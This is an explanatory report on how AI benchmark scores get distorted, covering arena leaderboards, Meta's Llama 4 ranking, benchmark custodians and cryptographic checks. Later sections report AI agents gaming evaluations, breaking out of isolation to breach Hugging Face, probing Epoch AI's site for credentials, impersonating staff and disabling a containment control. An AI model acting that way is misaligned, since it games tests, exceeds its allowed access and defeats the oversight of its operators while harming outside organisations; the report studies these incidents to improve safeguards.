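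To find out how much arena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of arena data in their training mix: 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from arena visitors, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of an older Llama model. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% with the 30% share and 49.9% with the 70% share, a relative gain of 112%. The improvement was apparently specific to arena-style questions, because scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

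LMArena objects that the result does not show a 112% gain on the arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge rather than human votes. The researchers anticipate this objection by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard rankings and the arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this type of question, so the size of the benefit on the live site remains unknown.

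Repeated questions are a more direct reason to expect some benefit. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025. A developer that trains on one month's questions has therefore seen part of the next month's test, which is a mild form of contamination. Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies use the data in this way, but they don't show that any particular company did. Doing so would not have broken the site's rules. The site is now called Arena, and its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the operators share conversations with developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models.

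### Competing interests and new rules

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on LMArena's leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that the study began after they noticed LMArena showing one of their own models less often than proprietary ones. LMArena has an interest too, since it needs the big developers to keep supplying models. It says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and let any developer test as many variants as LMArena had room for. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

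If that is right, the charge of favouritism looks weaker. The charge of selective disclosure doesn't depend on favouritism, because a leaderboard is still misleading if everyone publishes the best of many attempts. In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that this answer did not address the withdrawn scores.

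The rules have changed since then, though not on this point. Under the 30 April 2026 version, Arena does not let anyone pause or stop a public model's test once it has begun, and it publishes the score when the test is complete. A company that wants a score before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Neither rule appears in the September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025). Arena has also stopped favouring high-scoring models by default when it chooses which public models to show, and it keeps a public list of those it has retired.

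But companies can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they like. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated later version, still allows this and sets no numerical limit. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. In 2025 LMArena promised a threshold of 2,000 votes, but only for companies that tested more than ten models at once. A developer preparing a launch could therefore repeat what Meta did before Llama 4.

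### The Llama 4 model that nobody could download

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 with one of its models, Maverick, in second place on the arena, but the ranked model was not the one Meta released. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version". Willison missed this at first, even while writing a detailed review of the release, and had to add a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* after reporting the ranking.

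In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to optimise for human preference. They released more than 2,000 of its battles for public inspection and said they would update their rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule at the time specifically prohibited customised versions, and that Meta had correctly put "Experimental" in the model's name.

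The difference between the versions was large. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released model ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A user's post in the article put it in 32nd place.

A Meta executive denied accusations that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher benchmark scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. LeCun later contradicted this, saying that the results were fudged. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" afterwards (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*). It is hard to tell how much the sidelining was a punishment for the benchmarks, since Llama 4 had also flopped as a product.

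Outsiders noticed the switch almost immediately, because Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version and anyone could download the released model and compare the two. Finding the 27 private variants took months of data collection, and their scores are still secret. The chance of detection can therefore differ greatly between two practices of the same company, even on the same leaderboard and in the same launch.

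### One model, several correct scores

Even a single version of a model can have more than one accurate ranking, and a company could quote whichever suited it. The arena's Style Control setting reduces the effect of answers' length and formatting on the rankings. With the setting on, Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

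Tests of agents leave even more room for choice, because an agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and passes information back to it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site's coding leaderboard had two entries for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. One named the Codex harness and the other named no harness. The entry names also included the model's effort level, which is how much computation it may spend on a problem. Separate entries at least let readers know that the two results come from different tests.

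The scoring rule also matters. Until October 2026, one of Arena's measures for agents counted how many steps a model needed to recover from a failed command, so a model that never made a mistake got no credit. When Arena changed the measure to count failures per command, many models moved up or down even though they had not changed.

Most published scores come with much less information. Reuel and colleagues compared groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same model on the same metric. In 51.9% of these groups, the scores diverged by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. They also found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation their scheme asks for. In one of their examples, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 is labelled "MATH" but belongs to a version called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. A reader who sees only the short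 name could easily compare it with a score from a different set of problems.

Some of the divergence must be innocent, since two competent testers can reasonably choose different settings. But a company that tries several reasonable settings and reports the best score gets the same kind of gain as one that tests several variants. If it does not publish the settings, readers cannot tell this practice from an innocent choice.

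### When the model cheats

A model can also distort a test without any decision by the developer. NIST defines evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model finds information during the test that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

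Unlike ordinary contamination, solution contamination can affect a model that finished training before the benchmark existed. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models try to fix old bugs in public software. People have already fixed these bugs, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the solution. Grader gaming is also possible on this benchmark because code is scored by running a set of tests, which it can sometimes pass without fixing the bug.

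NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs with an AI tool, and people then confirmed the cases of successful cheating. The search may have missed cases, so the rates it found are lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of logs showed success through solution contamination and 0.2% through grader gaming. Successful cheating appeared in 0.3% of logs for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and 4.8% for an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common.

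Cheating rates of a fraction of a percent would hardly affect a ranking, but a rate of almost 5% could reverse the order of two models a few points apart if only one of them cheats. The logs come from models current in 2025 or earlier, and NIST warned that the problem may grow as models get better at finding loopholes.

CAISI's setup was also partly to blame, because it allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. Another evaluator might have blocked access, and both could have published their scores in good faith.

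### Would a promise not to falsify have helped?

The table applies the narrowest version of the promise, under which a company may not publish a score it knows is false.

| Practice | Would the narrow promise forbid it? | What would forbid or expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing many private variants and publishing the best | No | Publishing every run |
| Training on questions from arena visitors | No | Disclosing the use of arena data, or testing on secret questions |
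| Showing some companies' models more often | No, since the site does this and not the developer | Publishing how often each model appears |
| Getting a customised Llama 4 ranked and releasing another | No, because Meta labelled it as experimental | Ranking only the released version |
| Using different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks, as LeCun alleges | Only if Meta presented the scores as those of one model | Naming the exact version beside every score |
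| Quoting the most favourable setup | No | Publishing the settings |
| Leaving up a score that the model got by cheating | Yes, once the company knows | Reviewing the logs and correcting the score |

A company that wanted to look better than it was had little need to lie, because it could choose what to publish. A promise of honesty was therefore easy to make, and it should not reassure rivals much. A useful promise would have to cover the choice of what to publish.

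### Reporting rules that would close the gaps

Singh and colleagues ask the arena to permanently publish the results of every variant, including private ones, and want developers to disclose how many they tested before a launch. If readers could see all 27 scores, they could judge the best one properly. Suppose the scores average 1,380 with a standard deviation of 20 and the highest is 1,420. Luck alone would produce a lead of that size, so it isn't evidence that the winning version is better than the others.

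As Singh and colleagues accept, companies have a legitimate reason to test privately, since they may not want to reveal a product before it is ready. The arena could protect that secrecy and still disclose the results by keeping the variants anonymous during the test and publishing all their scores when the company launches the model. It would have to give up its long-standing policy of publishing results only for publicly available models.

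A ban on retraction is also needed, or a company could avoid a bad result by withdrawing the variant before voting ends. Arena already has such a rule for public models, so extending it to private ones looks feasible. Singh and colleagues would combine the ban with a published limit, for example three variants per company at a time. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of three identical copies gains about 17 points from luck, compared with 40 for the best of 27. The limit would have to cover all the variants tested for a launch, because a company allowed three at a time could still test 27 in nine weeks by replacing them weekly.

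Every score should also be listed with the exact model version tested, and that version should be the one customers can get. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* required the tested model to stay unchanged while it was on the leaderboard. Arena's 2026 rules drop this wording and rely largely on the developer's written confirmation. Checking that confirmation is a separate technical problem.

Reports on agent tests should also state the settings, including the harness, the effort level and whether the model had internet access. NIST encourages evaluators who publish results to describe how they reviewed the logs. Without that description, readers can't tell whether a score was checked and found clean or was never checked.

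A developer could get around some of this by choosing its best variant in-house, on a test like ArenaHard, and submitting only that one. This would matter less than it seems, because the arena's votes would have played no part in the choice, so luck in the in-house test would not inflate the public score. The chosen variant might still be specialized in arena-style questions, but its score would fairly measure how well it answers them.

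The same reasoning doesn't help with benchmarks that developers run themselves, because they publish their in-house result and no one outside the company can tell how many attempts it took.

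## Can a neutral third party protect benchmarks from the companies being tested?

A developer that tests its own model can rerun a benchmark until it gets a score it likes. It loses that option if a custodian holds the questions, runs the test and publishes the result. But the custodian still has to send the questions to the model, usually on the developer's computers, and somebody has to pay for the custodian's work.

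### The path of a test question

Someone writes a benchmark question and works out the answer. The custodian stores both and decides who may see them. To run a test, the custodian sends the question to a model and collects the reply. Whoever operates the model's computers can read the question when it arrives. The custodian then scores the reply and decides what to publish. A company could gain an unfair advantage at any of these stages, so securing the stored questions is not enough.

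ARC Prize Foundation and Epoch AI organise this work differently. The foundation is a non-profit that produces ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. The foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* sets out its testing rules. Epoch's benchmark, FrontierMath, had 350 problems, only twelve of them public, when Epoch AI published *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

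| | ARC-AGI, semi-private set | ARC-AGI, private set | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the questions | The foundation | The foundation | Mathematicians working with Epoch |
| Who holds them | The foundation | The foundation and a few trusted parties | Epoch, and OpenAI for most of them |
| Who runs the test | The foundation, through the company's interface | The contest organisers, using code that contestants submit | Epoch, or OpenAI when it tests its own models |
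| Who can read the questions during the test | The company | The organisers and the contest's host | The company whose model takes the test |
| Who publishes the score | The foundation | The foundation | Epoch, or OpenAI for its own tests |

Protecting a benchmark also depends on the people who write its questions. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a problem for Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, and Epoch gave him reports on an AI system's eleven attempts to solve it, only one of which was correct. He published statistics about the attempts but left out the mathematics, because describing the successful method would have helped anyone preparing a model for the test. A stolen answer key would also be a very small file, since FrontierMath answers are typically a single number or short expression.

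### Public, semi-private and private questions

A public test set is useful for research, but a high score on it is almost useless as proof of ability because anyone can download the questions and a model may have memorised them. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore reports leading scores only on questions it has not published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation also runs the tests itself, which avoids the differences in method that make self-reported scores hard to compare, according to its *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*.

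The private set gets the strongest protection. The foundation uses it for an annual contest in which teams submit programs, so it does not have to send them the questions. During the 2025 contest, a live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private set. The organisers scored submissions on the private set only once, after the contest closed, and teams had to publish their solutions before receiving that score, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025*.

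If a team submits many versions to the live leaderboard and keeps the best, part of its lead will come from luck, as on Chatbot Arena. That luck does not carry over to a new set of questions that the team can attempt only once.

But the companies with the most advanced models do not want to hand over their programs. The foundation tests those models on the semi-private set. It keeps these questions from the public but has to send them to the companies' computers.

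### What a company can learn from being tested

To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the custodian has to send the questions there in readable form. The developer could then store them, pay experts to solve them and train its next model on the solutions. Keeping the answer key secret helps little if the developer can work out the answers.

ARC Prize Foundation protects its questions mainly by contract. Every company it tests must agree not to store what the foundation sends (zero data retention), and some also sign confidentiality agreements. The foundation also switches off web search, because a model's searches could reveal a question to other websites. It acknowledges that questions may leak over time, so it calls them "semi-private".

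An outsider cannot easily see whether a company has deleted a file, so the foundation looks for indirect evidence by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. It verifies a score submitted by an outside team only if the two results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. It also watches whether the gap narrows over the years, since leaked questions would raise the semi-private scores.

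This check could miss a company that trained on both sets, because both scores would rise and the gap between them might not change. The warning sign also depends on the version of the test. On ARC-AGI-3 the public questions are harder, so the foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private set, and a leak of the semi-private questions would widen the gap instead of narrowing it. If a model that hadn't seen the questions would score 5 points higher on the semi-private set than on the public one, a leak could add nearly 10 more points before the gap exceeded the limit.

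Replacing the questions is probably a better defence. The foundation releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly once a year, so stolen questions soon lose most of their value. In the earlier two-developer model, this reduces the temptation g even if nobody detects the theft.

The custodian could avoid exposing the questions by running the model on its own computers. This is feasible for models whose parameters anyone can download. When the developer of such a model offers no interface of its own, the foundation uses another company's service, so the questions go to that company rather than to the developer. For other models, the developer would have to trust the custodian with the parameters, which are its most valuable secret. Secure hardware might let each side keep its secrets from the other, but that needs technical proof as well as a neutral custodian.

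### Rules for the custodian

A custodian could favour one company without leaking anything, by giving it more attempts or by publishing its bad results late. The foundation's rules address both. It uses a single run for each score instead of averaging several. It publishes within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public, and sponsors cannot extend the deadline. If it tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort and leaves one out, it promises to say so and explain why.

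The 30-day deadline starts only when a model is released, so if a company has a model tested and never releases it, the public might not learn of a poor result. The foundation reduces this risk by declining to act as a development tool, and companies should not expect repeated rounds of testing. It does not state a limit on how many unreleased models each company can have tested, though such a limit would be easy to add.

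Companies can still choose which verified score to advertise. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3 with both a minimal harness that is the same for every developer and one with memory features that the developer designed. In the foundation's September 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the minimal harness and 99.9% with the one that had memory features. The foundation labels the two results separately, so readers of the original page can tell them apart.

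The foundation mainly verifies commercial models from companies whose interfaces bring in more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build a model that works well in general. This is weak protection, because Meta was a far larger company than that when it entered a customised version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena.

AI companies are among the foundation's donors, and some also give it free use of their models. The foundation discloses these gifts and says that donors have no influence over tests and no access to secret questions. Staff and board members must withdraw from decisions about any company in which they own shares or where they may soon work. An academic panel reviews the policy but not every result. If the foundation concludes that someone has manipulated a score, it can remove the score, announce the reason and permanently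 exclude the offender. Exclusion would hurt a company that wants to advertise its scores, but companies don't put down a deposit that they could lose.

### The FrontierMath funding dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its main sponsor, OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a planned hold-out set. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and advertised a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch added the sponsorship to its paper that day.

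Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them, although the contract did not stop Epoch from telling them this much. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, made the complaint public. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that his organisation should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal. As a further safeguard, he mentioned a hold-out set that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch was still working on that set, though readers could easily have thought it was ready. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, was more careful. He believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not "vouch for it" before testing the model on the hold-out set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly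 funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

There is no evidence that he was wrong. But a customer comparing o3 with a rival's model in December 2024 had to rely on the word of the company that owned the test. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's sponsorship in its announcement that month, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them. OpenAI's rivals were also at a disadvantage, because Epoch may not share the commissioned problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, its staff could study them to see what kind of mathematics they covered.

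The planned hold-out set had 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other 250 than on these 50, Epoch would have reason to suspect contamination. How much better it would have to do depends on luck. For a model that solves 25% of such problems, the standard deviation of its score is about 6.1 points on 50 problems and 2.7 on 250. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of

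√(6.1² + 2.7²) ≈ 6.7 points

If Epoch accepted a 5% risk of a false accusation, it would have to ignore any gap below about 11 points. The gap would exceed this limit about 98% of the time if contamination added 25 points to the score on the 250 problems, and about 44% of the time if it added 10 points.

Even the lower figure would be useful. In the two-developer model, a detection probability of 0.44 and a false accusation rate of 0.05 make honesty worthwhile for any company with a δ of at least about 0.65, compared with 0.87 or more when outsiders catch only one act of manipulation in ten. The calculation assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard and that OpenAI does not work out the 50 missing solutions. OpenAI has the questions, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them, making the comparison useless. A stronger hold-out set would also keep the questions secret, at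 least until the custodian ran the test.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It also stressed that it is free to test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the results. These changes address the secrecy but do not change who owns the problems, and OpenAI went on to commission a further set of harder ones. A written ban on training on the problems, with a penalty for breaking it, would have been more credible than a verbal promise.

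### When a developer buys into the custodian

A sponsor's influence depends on its contract, but an owner usually has much more power because it can replace managers who refuse its requests.

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and datasets, and ARC Prize Foundation publishes test results there. Nvidia supplies chips to most of the leading developers and also releases its own models. As the owner, it could in principle look at datasets that users have marked as private, display some companies' models more prominently or change the terms of hosting. This would matter little for the foundation's published results, which anyone can already read. A benchmark author who kept an answer key in a private dataset on the site would have more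 reason to move it.

A company being tested can also buy a large stake in its tester, as Meta did with Scale AI. Scale prepares training data for AI developers and runs leaderboards with secret questions. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI development. Meta cannot use votes to order Scale to hand over test questions. But Scale's former head now works for a competitor on those leaderboards, and Scale's remaining managers may feel pressure to favor a company that owns almost half the firm.

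No public evidence shows that either deal has led to a leaked question or an altered score, but a leak would be hard to notice and rivals can't rule one out. Some dependence of this kind is also difficult to avoid. Google, for example, has owned Kaggle, which hosts the ARC Prize contest, since 2017. Custodians could at least require in their contracts that a host delete or return all secret questions before a developer buys a share in it. They could also keep the answers on their own computers and use outside platforms only for material that is already public.

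### The breach of Hugging Face

So far the person tempted to look at the answers has been an employee. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents tried to get the material, although nobody at the company had told them to.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known security flaws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The agents got online although OpenAI had not given them internet access. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), they correctly guessed that Hugging Face hosted the answer sheet and broke into its systems. OpenAI said that the agents had become "hyperfocused" on their score. METR (2026), which later investigated the attack, concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Knowing either the answers or the scoring method could help a model score well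 without doing the task.

The episode involved roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, according to Redwood Research, a non-profit that also examined it. The agents gained control of several Hugging Face servers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It said the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its credentials, according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews. OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later.

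OpenAI could have promised that no employee would look for the answers, and this breach would not have broken that promise. Its staff had not tried to cheat, and a fraudulently high score on a hacking test would hardly have helped the company, since it would have made the model look more dangerous. The breach happened because an agent pursued a high score and the test environment failed to contain it. The usual reasoning about incentives therefore does not explain it.

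ExploitGym's developers designed an environment with tight limits on network access. But Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on the benchmark, told ZDNET that companies are free to replace it with their own. ZDNET suggested that OpenAI may have left out a precaution that the benchmark's developers take. This was partly speculation, because OpenAI had not yet published the details of its setup. A custodian that lets AI companies run a test themselves has to specify how the test environment is isolated as well as the questions, or it cannot know what the agents were able to reach.

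OpenAI has since said it will restrict internet access further, isolate agents from one another more strictly, monitor their written reasoning more closely and raise the alarm faster. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Agents on Epoch's website

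Three months later, agents targeted FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing how agents behave when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and records of past FrontierMath tests, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number at 80, perhaps because it counts the agents in the whole experiment. Epoch noticed the activity and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees,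 and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. The agents also tried more than 200 times to open the FrontierMath test records.

These were attempts, and the news reports do not describe any theft of real problems, answers or test records. In one later run, agents obtained credentials and completed their task, but on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site.

Trajectory had not asked Epoch for permission. It found out what had happened by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations then agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site, and they did so again after Trajectory blocked them. From 26 October Epoch took part in further experiments, this time knowing the agents would have internet access. The agents again reached Epoch's live systems and sent more than 65,000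 requests to the decoy.

Trajectory suspended all its tests on 2 November, as GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports. It has admitted that it should have asked for Epoch's consent and added more safeguards, and it now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. But the isolation has to hold when agents try to bypass it. When Trajectory cut agents off from the internet and gave them a fake control that appeared to block their connection, the agents disabled the control in all three completed runs.

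Government testers have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that none of the incidents disclosed by early August happened in ordinary commercial use, and that the tests had weaker safeguards or looser conditions than customers normally get. That is a good reason not to assume that every customer's agent will behave the same way, but it is less reassuring for custodians, because they deal with models under test.

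Custodians also have to defend themselves against human attackers. METR (2026) reported two attempts by outsiders to break into its systems earlier in the year. In one, the attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

### What a developer would have to promise for its agents

A developer cannot honestly promise that its agents will never go after an answer key, but it can promise to make this difficult, watch for it and deal with the result. Before a test, it could use the benchmark authors' isolated environment or show the custodian that its own is at least as strict. During the test, it could have people or software review the agents' actions as they happen, with the authority to stop the run. Trajectory, by contrast, read the transcripts only after the agents had spent hours on Epoch's website. The developer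 should tell the affected custodian at once, so that the custodian can replace any questions that may have leaked.

Unintended breaches are harder to handle. Punishing them all as deliberate tampering would lead to more false accusations, but excusing them all would let a company benefit from agents that cheat and reward it for supervising them less.

The custodian could separate the score from the penalty. It would cancel any score from a test in which agents reached forbidden material, whoever was at fault, so that the company could not benefit from the breach. The company would face a fine or exclusion only if it had failed to provide the promised isolation, ignored warnings or delayed its report. It is easier for outsiders to check test records for these failures than to establish what anyone intended. This would not settle what the company owes the victim, and California has already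 sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

The promise must also specify who is responsible. Trajectory ran the agents that targeted Epoch's records, using a model that it says came from Google, with the safeguards in the model's interface switched on. A promise about Google's own benchmark tests would not have covered those agents. Google can't supervise every customer as closely as its own staff, but it could forbid customers to test agents on a custodian's live systems without consent, cut off those who do, and help the custodian trace the activity.

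## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove that a result is authentic?

A neutral custodian makes a benchmark harder to rig, but outsiders still have to trust the custodian, and usually the developer too, about which model answered the questions. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust with evidence that outsiders can check themselves. Calling a result "authentic" involves at least four claims, which need different methods to prove.

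| Claim | Method |
|---|---|
| The custodian fixed the test in advance | A hash commitment to the questions, answers and scoring program |
| This model took the test | A hash commitment to the model, tied to its answers by a zero-knowledge proof or a secure processor |
| The score follows from the answers | A zero-knowledge proof, a secure processor or a second run by a checker |
| Nobody deleted or changed the result afterwards | A tamper-evident log |

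### Fixing the test and the model in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With the widely used SHA-256, the fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can recompute its fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A company can therefore commit itself to a file without revealing it by publishing the fingerprint, which is called a hash commitment.

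A custodian and a developer could use two of them as follows:

1. On Monday the custodian puts the questions, answers and scoring program into one file, adds a long random number and publishes the fingerprint, T.
2. The developer publishes M, the fingerprint of a file with the model's parameters and the settings for the test.
3. On Tuesday the custodian runs the test and announces a score of 71%.
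4. On Wednesday a checker whom both sides accept receives the two files in confidence and recomputes the fingerprints. If they match T and M, neither side has changed its file since Monday.

The random number, called a salt, protects files that outsiders could guess. If someone commits to a whole-number score between 0 and 100 without a salt, a reader can compute all 101 possible fingerprints and find the one that matches.

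Matching fingerprints do not show that the developer's computers actually ran model M on Tuesday. To find out, the checker has to repeat all or a random part of the test, and the second run may not give exactly the same answers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the results of ordinary floating-point arithmetic depend on details such as the order of additions, and that one changed token (a word or part of a word) changes every later one. The checker therefore has to allow some difference, which leaves a little room for cheating. The checker also needs the model's parameters, which most leading developers will not hand over.

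The exchange also doesn't stop a developer from publishing 27 fingerprints, having all 27 models tested and advertising the best. But readers would know there were 27, whereas they didn't know how many models Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena. To ensure this, the custodian only has to refuse to test any model whose fingerprint is not already public.

### Committing to a score before knowing whose it is

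*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies the same idea to scores. Many benchmarks use an AI model to judge other models' answers, and the judge may favour a developer it recognises. In the paper's proposal, the judge receives an answer without the name of the model that wrote it, chooses a score and sends a salted fingerprint of the score to a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are hard to change. The answering model then reveals its identity, the judge publishes the score and the salt, and a program on the ledger checks that they match the fingerprint.

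The pilot had 58 questions, seven judges and three answering models. Each judge scored answers with and without the name of the model that wrote them. The largest reported effect was on questions about the international conflict over computer chips, where the judge GLM 5.1 scored answers from the Indian model Sarvam M 7 points higher when the name was shown (p = 0.0249).

This is weak evidence of bias. Three of the 36 comparisons in the two main results tables have a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. The paper's formula also subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive gap should mean that adding the name lowered the score, but the text treats it as a rise. Pardasani and Singh describe the work as a pilot and say many of the results need repeating on a larger scale.

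The commitment would be useful even if the bias were small, because it stops a judge from revising a score after learning whose answer it was. It can't show that the judge didn't already know. The judge might recognise a model's style, as Pardasani and Singh admit, or the person operating the judge might know whose answer it is. Pardasani and Singh also demonstrated the ledger on Anvil, which simulates a blockchain on a single computer, so the pilot did not test whether independent parties would maintain the ledger honestly.

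### A log that reveals later changes

Suppose a leaderboard records four private tests of a company's models, with scores of 61, 58, 66 and 60. A tamper-evident log makes a fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and then combines the two results into a single value called the root. Real fingerprints are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses three-digit ones. It combines two fingerprints by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the products and keeping the last three digits.

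| | Original log | After a change to the second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the entries | 412, 087, 935, 260 | 412, 591, 935, 260 |
| Combined pairs | 845, 625 | 373, 625 |
| Root | 910 | 494 |

The leaderboard publishes the root, 910, on the day of the last test. If somebody later changes the 58 to 68, the second fingerprint changes, which changes the first pair and the root. Deleting the entry would also change the root. Anyone who kept the old root will notice either change. With the toy rule, a cheat could soon find another entry that leads back to 910, but this search is infeasible with a real hash function.

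The company can also prove that the third score is in the log without revealing the others. It shows the entry and the values 260 and 845, and a reader can compute the root from these. For a log of about a million entries, 20 such values are enough. When the leaderboard adds four more tests, the new root combines the old root with the root of the new entries, so the leaderboard can show that it has not changed the earlier entries.

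Hash trees of this kind take very little time to compute. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to the entire record of a language model's calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, and proving that one value was in that record took 0.007 milliseconds on average.

The keeper of the log can still cheat by showing one root to the public and another to a regulator. Readers have to compare the roots they receive, or several independent organisations have to store copies. The keeper can also edit entries it has not yet committed to, so a company that publishes a root once a month has up to a month to alter them.

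### Proving a score without revealing the model

The checker in the exchange above needed the developer's files. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need by letting a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret behind it. Here, the statement is that a model with fingerprint M produced certain answers, and the secret is the model's parameters.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built an early version for whole evaluations. Their software turns a model into a list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation was correct. The developer runs the test normally, keeps the inputs and outputs, and then computes a proof for each input and its output. Every proof contains the fingerprint of the model's parameters, so a reader can see that the same model answered every question. The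 developer can publish the answers for readers to mark, or prove the marking as well and reveal only the final score.

The method hides the model's parameters but not its general design. Readers have to trust the cryptography and the software, including the part that computes the score, but they don't have to trust a chip maker or an auditor.

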